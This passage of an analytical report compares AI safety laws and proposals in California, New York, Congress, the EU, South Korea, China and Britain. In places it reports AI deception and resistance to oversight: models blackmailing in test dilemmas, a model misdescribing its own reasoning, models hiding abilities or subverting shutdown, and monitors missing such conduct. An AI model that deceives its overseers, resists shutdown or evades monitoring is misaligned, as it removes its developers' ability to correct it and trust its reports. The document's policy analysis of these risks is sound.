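Newsom's objections to Wiener's bill did not include the opacity of models. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and wrote that California should adopt safety protocols. His first objection was that small models may also be dangerous, which researchers can test without understanding the models' internals. His second, that the bill ignored whether a model is used in high-risk settings, is harder to reconcile with what is known about models. A high-risk use is easy to recognise when the danger lies in the system's decision, such as refusing someone a loan. It is much harder to recognise when the danger lies in the model behaving unexpectedly, which may happen during a routine task or inside the developer's own offices.

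In a California Senate press release, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis and complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Scholars could nevertheless act on the request for trajectory analysis, and Newsom asked three of them to lead a report.

### The expert report

The leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Reviewers who commented on a March draft included Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of forecasts of AI catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025.

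The report takes no position on any bill. It generally favours "trust but verify", where developers publish information about their systems and outsiders have some way to check it. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, meaning secrecy about matters such as training data and safety testing. They recommend protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and creating a system for reporting harm after release.

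They partly accept Newsom's criticism of thresholds. Any measure of which models a law should cover is imperfect, whether it counts computing power or users, so they advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure as well as adjusting the threshold. They also warn that early choices by engineers and governments can shape a technology for decades, with the internet as their main example.

The report did not really provide the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had wanted. It offers historical cases, a discussion of evidence and a set of principles, but it does not forecast when models will reach dangerous abilities or resolve experts' disagreement about the probability of severe harm. It gave Newsom a justification for rules that do not depend on knowing either.

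### SB 53 and what the year's delay changed

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the act adopts key elements of the expert report. Officially named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, it took effect in January 2026.

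The law keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. They have to describe what they did to find out whether a model is safe, and must not make materially false statements about the risk, but the law doesn't require them to find that the model is safe.

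SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. One kind of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Excluding tests is useful because developers who had to report every deception they provoked would have a reason to stop looking for it. It also means Claude Opus 4's blackmail in fictional dilemmas was not a reportable incident.

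The deception clause is the closest any American statute comes to regulating hidden aims, but the opacity of models limits it in two ways. First, "deceptive" is hard to define for a model. Claude gave a false account of its own arithmetic, for example, but it was hardly trying to escape supervision. An official who has only the model's text must infer its purpose from a pattern of behaviour. Second, developers can report only the deceptions they catch. A company that reports three incidents in a year may have had only three, or it may have had 30 and caught a tenth of them. A year without reports could mean that the models were honest or that the monitoring was very poor. The reports would be much easier to interpret if developers also estimated how many violations their monitors miss, by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors flag.

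The law California passed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 was weaker. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law, SB 53, which dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, SB 53 also dropped the "kill switch" and third-party audits. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

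The second bill kept almost all of the disclosure requirements, along with incident reports, whistleblower protection and a planned public computing cluster for researchers. It also added a reference to models deceiving their developers. Laboratory findings probably contributed to this addition, because tests in which models blackmailed, schemed or hid their goals had attracted wide attention between the two bills. In that respect, a year of research led to a better-targeted rule.

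Research is a less plausible explanation for the loss of the stricter duties, because nobody had shown in the meantime that frontier models were safe or that developers could not take reasonable care. Industry opposition, the governor's stated wish to protect innovation and the threat of federal pre-emption (Congress overriding state law) explain the change more easily.

Most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025, so the delay meant California missed a year of published protocols and incident reports. The state probably missed few incident reports, because the bill covered only events that raised the risk of mass casualties or of damage on the scale of $500 million. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, would not have qualified. California more certainly lost a public record of what each developer promised to do and how those promises changed.

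SB 53 is also harder to update in one respect. SB 1047 would have had a state agency rewrite the computing threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year from 2027 and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. This protects developers from sudden changes by officials, but an outdated definition will remain until legislators replace it. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the law as a model for other states.

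### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The act resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier form of the bill that included annual third-party audits, but the version that passed had none. It forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Its list of safety incidents repeated SB 1047's phrase about a model acting other than at a user's request. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

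Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend it. The amendments, passed early in 2026, replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53, removed the ban on deployment, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The California and New York legislatures both began with a rule about which models developers could release and ended with one about what developers must disclose. This is weak evidence that the stricter rule was unworkable, because New York's governor could copy California's law and the same companies lobbied in both states. It does suggest that disclosure rules are the kind that can pass while the science is unsettled.

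New York kept two features that make its law more demanding than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which leaves even less time to explain them than California's 15 days. The amended act also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that oversees developers, publishes a yearly report and can write further rules. Its staff can learn to read safety frameworks critically, compare them and ask for what is missing. California's law sends incident reports to an emergency agency that mainly handles fires and earthquakes.

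### Congress and the freeze on state laws

The California report appeared while Congress was considering a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation (Government Technology, *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*). The House of Representatives had put the moratorium into a budget bill in May 2025, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

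Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies from 50 different sets of rules. That burden is real, but it has nothing to do with opacity. As a response to uncertainty, the proposal was badly designed. It would have fixed a policy for ten years in a field where models are replaced within months, and it included no federal duty to report evidence that the policy might be mistaken. If states had tried different rules, Congress would at least have had something to compare.

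On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its premise is that the government does not know enough about advanced AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Any developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would look for signs that a model might escape human control, including by hiding its abilities or subverting a shutdown, and use the results to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

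Of the American proposals, this bill comes closest to gathering knowledge before regulating. Access to weights would let government researchers apply interpretability tools themselves, which nobody can do from a published framework. The bill's main weakness is that a developer's right to release a model would depend on a programme that does not yet exist. If the department were slow to hire people who could test frontier models, developers would have to wait for permission to release them. Holding the weights of every leading model would also make the agency an attractive target for thieves.

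### Proposals of 2026

By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. A discussion draft invites comments before anyone formally introduces a bill, so opposition at that stage does less damage than it would before a vote.

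Senate leaders were meanwhile considering duties that California had given up. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were running the talks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. Under the terms they discussed, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

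How such a power would work for an opaque model depends heavily on who has to prove what. Suppose one advanced model in ten is truly unsafe, and that a government test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Then a model that fails the test has a 64 percent chance of being unsafe, and a model that passes still has a 2.3 percent chance:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.05}=0.64, \qquad \frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.95}\approx0.023.$$

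If the government must show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can block every model that fails a safety test. If a court requires clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers often put at around 75 percent, a failed test is not enough and the model goes on sale. If the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1 percent, even models that pass stay off the market. Congress can specify the burden of proof in the law or leave it to judges, and with tests as uncertain as today's, that burden might matter more than the definition of "unsafe".

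The draft would also override state AI laws. If it replaced California's and New York's reporting rules without a federal equivalent, officials could block a model but would have less information for deciding when to do so. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to test and verify their models with government experts, which would provide some of the missing information.

A bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban does not require a theory of model internals, and its supporters see the lack of one as a reason for the ban. But it would be hard to enforce. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at almost every mental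 task, and a developer cannot tell from a training plan exactly which abilities a model will have. Tests of the finished model could only detect a banned system after it had been built.

An enforceable ban would therefore need a proxy that officials can check before training, most likely computing power, and proxies go out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes $10^{28}$ operations to train now would take about $4\times10^{26}$ in three years. A permanent ban would require repeatedly lowering the threshold, and each reduction would ban more harmless models.

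Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any bill pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The two state laws are therefore the only American statutes written for the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

| Text | Duty | What it assumes someone can know | How lawmakers or officials can update it | Position in December 2026 |
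|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or give reasonable assurance of safety | What a model could do, including after others modify it | A new state division issues guidance | Superseded by the August text |
| SB 1047, final | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | What a careful developer would do, and roughly how risky the model is | An agency resets the computing threshold every year | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
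| SB 53 | Publish a framework and report incidents, including deception of the developer | What the developer itself did and noticed | A department recommends new definitions every year; the legislature decides | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Publish a protocol; deploy no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Roughly how risky the model is | The legislature amends it | Replaced by the amended text |
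| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | What the developer itself did and noticed | A state office can write further rules | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | States may not enforce their own AI rules | That ten years without state rules will do little harm | Congress repeals it | The Senate removed it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit models to federal testing before deployment | What government testers can find with full access | Test results feed a permanent plan; the programme expires after seven years | Not enacted |
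| Senate talks, September 2026 | Design to prevent catastrophe; the government may block a release | Whether a given model is unsafe, well enough to persuade a court | Unsettled | Not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Build no superintelligence | Which projects would lead to it | Congress amends it; a new department oversees the industry | Not enacted |

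## How laws in Europe and Asia treated unexplained behaviour

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires explanations mainly for systems with a defined and sensitive use, such as sorting job applications. For the most capable general-purpose models, which are the hardest to explain, it mostly requires testing and steps to reduce risk. California's and New York's laws require developers to report what their models did, but not to explain why.

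### Interpreting a high-risk system

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of a list of uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The company that develops the system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. The duties that concern explanation are in *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, whose official texts the European Commission publishes online. The EU postponed Article 13 in 2026, and it will apply to the listed uses from December 2027, according to the copy of *Article 13* published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

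Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also state how accurate each system is, what could reduce its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

A provider can do much of this without understanding the weights. Suppose a hiring system gives an applicant 62 points out of 100. If 310 of 500 earlier recruits with about that score passed their probation, the employer can read the score as a 62 percent chance of success, plus or minus about 4 points. A weather forecast can be interpreted in the same way. But the figure describes people with similar scores and doesn't show why this applicant got 62 and not 80. It also goes out of date when the provider changes the model.

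Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. It is hard to know when to override an opaque system. An overseer who rechecks a random tenth of the decisions will find about a tenth of the errors. To find more without rechecking everything, the overseer needs some sign of which outputs to doubt. The article refers to the interpretation tools "available", so it relies on existing science.

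The Act relies on extra people instead of better explanations when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another bodily trait. The deployer may not act until two competent people have separately confirmed the match, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, one false match in a hundred would get through. More would probably get through in practice, because both people look at the same photograph.

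Providers have to build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible". They can also meet the duty by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, so the duty remains even when building measures in isn't feasible. The main requirement of Article 13 has no feasibility exception. Read literally, it bars a provider from selling a system for a high-risk use if deployers can't interpret its output, even if the system does well in tests. That is stricter than American drug law, which lets companies sell medicines when nobody can explain how they work. How much stricter depends on what standards bodies and courts accept as "sufficiently transparent".

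### A refused phone contract

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might say that it refuses loans to anyone who scores below 50, that the applicant scored 47 and that a loan officer agreed, without explaining why the system gave that score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, insists that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. The bank's explanation would hardly do that.

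Article 86 will probably have limited effect, according to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. It applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. A ruling on the GDPR is therefore the best guide to what European judges will accept as an explanation.

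An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019. When she tried to enforce that decision, a Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value.

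In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that a credit agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that a customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that a detailed account of every step is not enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

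The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This method works on opaque models too. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the applicant's data and $\tau$ the pass mark. The lender looks for an altered version $x'$, as close to $x$ as possible, such that

$$f(x) < \tau \quad\text{but}\quad f(x') \ge \tau.$$

Suppose the applicant scored 47, and her score rises to 51 when the lender changes her debts from €9,000 to €6,000. She now has a useful fact about the decision, which the lender found by running the model a few more times.

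Explaining a lending decision by naming a change that would have reversed it has limits. Several different changes may each reverse the result, and the lender can choose which one to mention. Some changes describe an impossible applicant, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of work experience. A language model that reads a free-text application might change its answer because one word changed. Telling the applicant this would be accurate, but it would also give her good grounds for a complaint.

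The agency knew how it had calculated the score but kept the method secret, so the case was about secrecy more than opacity. But the words "actually applied" also matter for opaque models, because they rule out asking a chatbot why it rejected someone and passing on the answer. Claude described carrying the one in an addition it had done differently, and a bank's chatbot could similarly invent a reason for refusing a loan. The judgment leaves open what a company must do if nobody can describe the principles its model applied. A strict answer would keep such models out of fully automated decisions about people. That would be reasonable for loans, where simpler scoring methods exist, and would give lenders a reason to pay for better explanations.

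### Testing instead of explanation

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, meets this standard. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission but allows the provider to argue that its model is an exception. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and inform companies that build on them. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

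The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must test the models, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Assessing a risk includes assessing its sources, but the article doesn't require providers to explain why a model behaves as it does.

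The difference makes sense because someone who has lost a job opportunity needs reasons to contest the decision, whereas the public needs protection from a model that helps people make weapons, whether or not anyone understands it. The two sets of duties conflict when a firm builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model. The firm has to make the tool's output interpretable, although it didn't train the model and may have no access to its weights. Article 53 entitles the firm to information about the model's abilities and limits, but the model's developer may be unable to tell it more.

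### The code's allowance for ignorance

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance in another adequate way. The code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. They also explain much more precisely than the Act what a company should do when it doesn't understand its model.

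Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, and may proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sets a level at the point where a model helps novices through half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. In tests, the model gets them through 35 percent. If better prompting later raised earlier models' results by 10 points, and the company expects updates to add another 10, it should plan for 55 percent, treat the level as reached and strengthen its safeguards. Better tests would narrow this 20-point margin and might save the company the expense of stronger safeguards, so it has a commercial reason to improve them. A weakness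 of the code is that it sets no minimum margin. The company chooses one and justifies it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The code also covers a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, including deceiving people, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI systems. Companies must base their risk levels on capabilities and may add propensities. A level based only on capabilities can show whether a model could evade its overseers but not whether it would. Capabilities are easier to measure, but the rule lets a company pay little attention to hidden aims when it sets its levels. Testers must still use the best available methods to keep a model from deceiving them during tests.

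The code treats evidence from model internals as something testers may need. Where appropriate, companies must give testers access to activations and the model's written reasoning, along with enough time to test. The code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. It also lists a lack of explainability as a source of systemic risk. But no company has to produce an interpretability result before releasing a model, which fits Amodei's view that the field was too immature for such a rule.

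Two reporting duties cover problems that researchers have since documented. Companies must describe the limits of their safety measures, for example if training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes that behaviour harder to detect later. Anthropic found this problem when it trained Claude on near copies of its test scenarios. Companies must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect whether safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. Regulators can therefore learn that they are losing evidence while some of it remains.

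After a serious incident, the first report is due before anyone is likely to know the cause:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

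The company adds an analysis of the root cause later, and must submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code defines the analysis as an account of the model's outputs and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. An engineer can write this from logs. The code allows a company to lack some of this information after an accident, but the company has to record what is missing.

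Companies can also avoid some duties by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This exemption doesn't help with the most capable model on the market, and neither did a similar one in the spring version of California's SB 1047. For other models, it saves money that companies can spend on testing the newest ones.

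### Keeping the rules current

The European Commission can change the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, representing national governments, objects. It can also designate models below the threshold based on criteria such as test results, number of users or access to tools, according to a Commission guide. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, so the European threshold is easier to correct.

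The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought it would soon need correcting. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked for regular reviews of the code, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases.

The code's definition of "state of the art" also helps it keep up with research. Signatories often have to use methods at the forefront of research that go beyond developers' current best practice. If interpretability tools become good enough, companies may have to use them even if no one amends the code. But a company and the AI Office could easily disagree about when the tools are good enough. The Commission's guidelines can't settle that dispute, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

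### South Korea's exception

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Like the EU's Act, it has separate duties for sensitive uses and for frontier models. The sensitive uses, which it calls high-impact, include student assessment, according to the English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

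Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to make and carry out a plan for explaining a high-impact system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, but only "within technically feasible limits", as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* puts it. Anguk Law Offices, a firm in Seoul, reads the clause the same way. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, omits this limit and says that companies must give a "meaningful explanation" of these things.

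The exception could reward companies for selling systems that are hard to explain. Suppose one company sells hiring software that adds up points for 12 listed qualifications, so the company can state exactly how the software reached each result. Another sells a slightly more accurate neural network and says that a full explanation isn't feasible. The second company would have less to disclose because its product is harder to understand. In the EU, its customers would still have to be able to interpret the output.

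Officials or judges could close much of this gap by deciding what counts as feasible. Any company that can run its model can change an applicant's data and report how the output changes, so it could meet a duty to provide that kind of explanation even if it couldn't describe the internal computation. If Korean regulators don't set such a minimum, companies will decide for themselves how much explanation is possible, and those with clearer systems will have to explain more than their competitors.

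The Act requires developers of frontier models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, combined with criteria that the science minister publishes. South Korea thus follows the European pattern of requiring explanations for decisions about people and risk management for the most capable models.

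### China's tests of what models write

China issued binding rules for public generative AI services in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, a summary of the report *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, Krishnamurthy contrasts China's "command-and-control" approach, in which the state sets and enforces strict standards, with American reluctance to intervene in business.

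The first draft of the rules, published that April, required generated content to be true and accurate. No developer could have complied, because nobody knew how to build a language model that never produced falsehoods. Within three months, the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, replaced this with a requirement to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability.

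Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If officials inspect a service, the provider must explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. A developer can describe a model's design and training but can't explain why it gave a particular answer. If an inspector demanded that explanation, this duty would also be impossible to meet.

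In practice, companies can show compliance largely through tests of behaviour. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, they must sample at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. This standard is measurable and doesn't depend on interpretability, but a developer can train a model to pass familiar questions without making it safe on others. The tests also mainly cover forbidden or harmful content, especially political content, so a good score is poor evidence about a model's hidden aims.

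### Britain builds the testers first

Britain has spent public money on finding out what AI models do but has passed no law that binds frontier developers. A March 2023 government white paper left existing regulators to apply general principles to AI, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". That November the government created the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed any by early December 2026.

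The institute has produced useful findings, including that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. But it tests models with their developers' cooperation and can't order a company to submit its next model, keep that model's reasoning readable or delay a release. Developers have reasons to cooperate, such as free expert testing and a good reputation, but those reasons are weakest when a company expects an embarrassing result.

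The institute's staff are its main advantage. The leaders of the EU code's safety drafting admired how Britain had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering unusually high pay for government jobs, hiring faster and making recruiting trips to California. They urged the Commission to copy these methods and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, because they feared the office would otherwise be unable to follow developments at the frontier. The EU had given itself the right to see companies' safety reports before it had enough people to judge them. Britain had not secured that right.

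Each government could fill its own gap, but hiring experts and passing a law both take years. Doing both at once would cost little and would avoid relying on companies' goodwill in the meantime. The code already links the European and British systems. Companies that sign it must consider relevant information about risks from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, and it gives the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes Britain's, as an example. A finding from the British institute could therefore affect what a company must assess under European rules, while remaining only advice in Britain.

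## What has happened since the first laws

Some early AI laws took effect on schedule and others have slipped. The punctual ones require a small number of large developers to document and report their work. The late ones cover the far larger number of businesses that build or use AI to make decisions about people:

| Rule | First planned date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
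| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | In force |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | February 2026 | Replaced before it applied; the new law is due in January 2027 |
| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | Due in December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | Due in August 2028 |

A rule for 15 companies is easier to introduce than one for thousands, regardless of how well people understand neural networks, so this pattern alone is weak evidence about the effect of opacity. The reasons for each delay are more informative.

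### Europe's postponement

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for listed uses through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. Legislators separated it from a larger package on digital law and rushed it through to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

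The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, gives two main reasons. Standards bodies were late in preparing the technical standards that set out how companies can meet each duty, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise and certify high-risk systems. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

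Only the first reason could have much to do with the state of the science, and the preamble doesn't explain why the standards were late. The difficulty of writing a procedure for proving that people can interpret an opaque system's output may have slowed the work. But committees of companies and experts from many countries are also slow to write standards for ordinary products.

The European Commission first proposed an if-then rule that linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates make it harder for companies, which sit on the committees that write the standards, to delay their own obligations by working slowly. However, if the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will again have to choose between postponing the duties and enforcing rules that companies don't know how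 to meet.

Politics also played a part. The Council presented the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe, and it is one of ten packages that also simplify rules on agriculture and defence. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Unfinished standards and complaints from European business fit the result better than the American pressure emphasised by the essay in The Regulatory Review. If that pressure had decided the outcome, the duties on general-purpose models should have been the first to go, because they fall mainly on very large American companies. Steptoe notes that the omnibus did not suspend or defer them, though American officials may have got less than they asked for.

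The EU also used the same regulation to add a new ban within months, in a case where the harm was already visible. After a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, legislators prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers images of child sexual abuse. It applies to systems intended to make such images and to any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can check much of this by running the system.

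The omnibus also loosened a duty in force since February 2025, which required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Businesses, especially small ones, found this burdensome, and the new text only requires them to support their staff in learning about AI. The EU took nearly 18 months to change this fairly minor rule, even though a bill already moving through Parliament could include the change. Updating AI rules to keep up with research could take as long.

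### Colorado's law, replaced before it applied

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed an act requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring program that unfairly turns away older applicants. The state later moved the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The replacement will apply from January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

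DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact. Companies must instead meet transparency and documentation rules when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone. A person who receives an adverse decision can correct inaccurate information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many of the industries likely to make such decisions are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

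Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about over-regulation, and links the same worries to the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and to the EU's delay. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the new text, which had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

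None of these reasons is a discovery about how AI systems behave, so Colorado is a poor example of early laws misjudging the technology. It is a better example of a legislature passing a demanding law before it had the political support to enforce it. Because the original duty never applied, nobody found out what it would have cost employers or whether it would have reduced discrimination.

Repeated postponement may also have undermined one benefit of legislating early. In Fagan and Khan's model, people prepare for a rule once lawmakers announce its date, but only if they believe the date. A Colorado lender that paid for impact assessments in 2025 did work that the law no longer requires, while a competitor that ignored the act saved the money. Both are likely to take the state's next deadline less seriously.

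### What a year of disclosure has produced

SB 53 is a better test of whether process rules produce knowledge, because developers have had to obey it since January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

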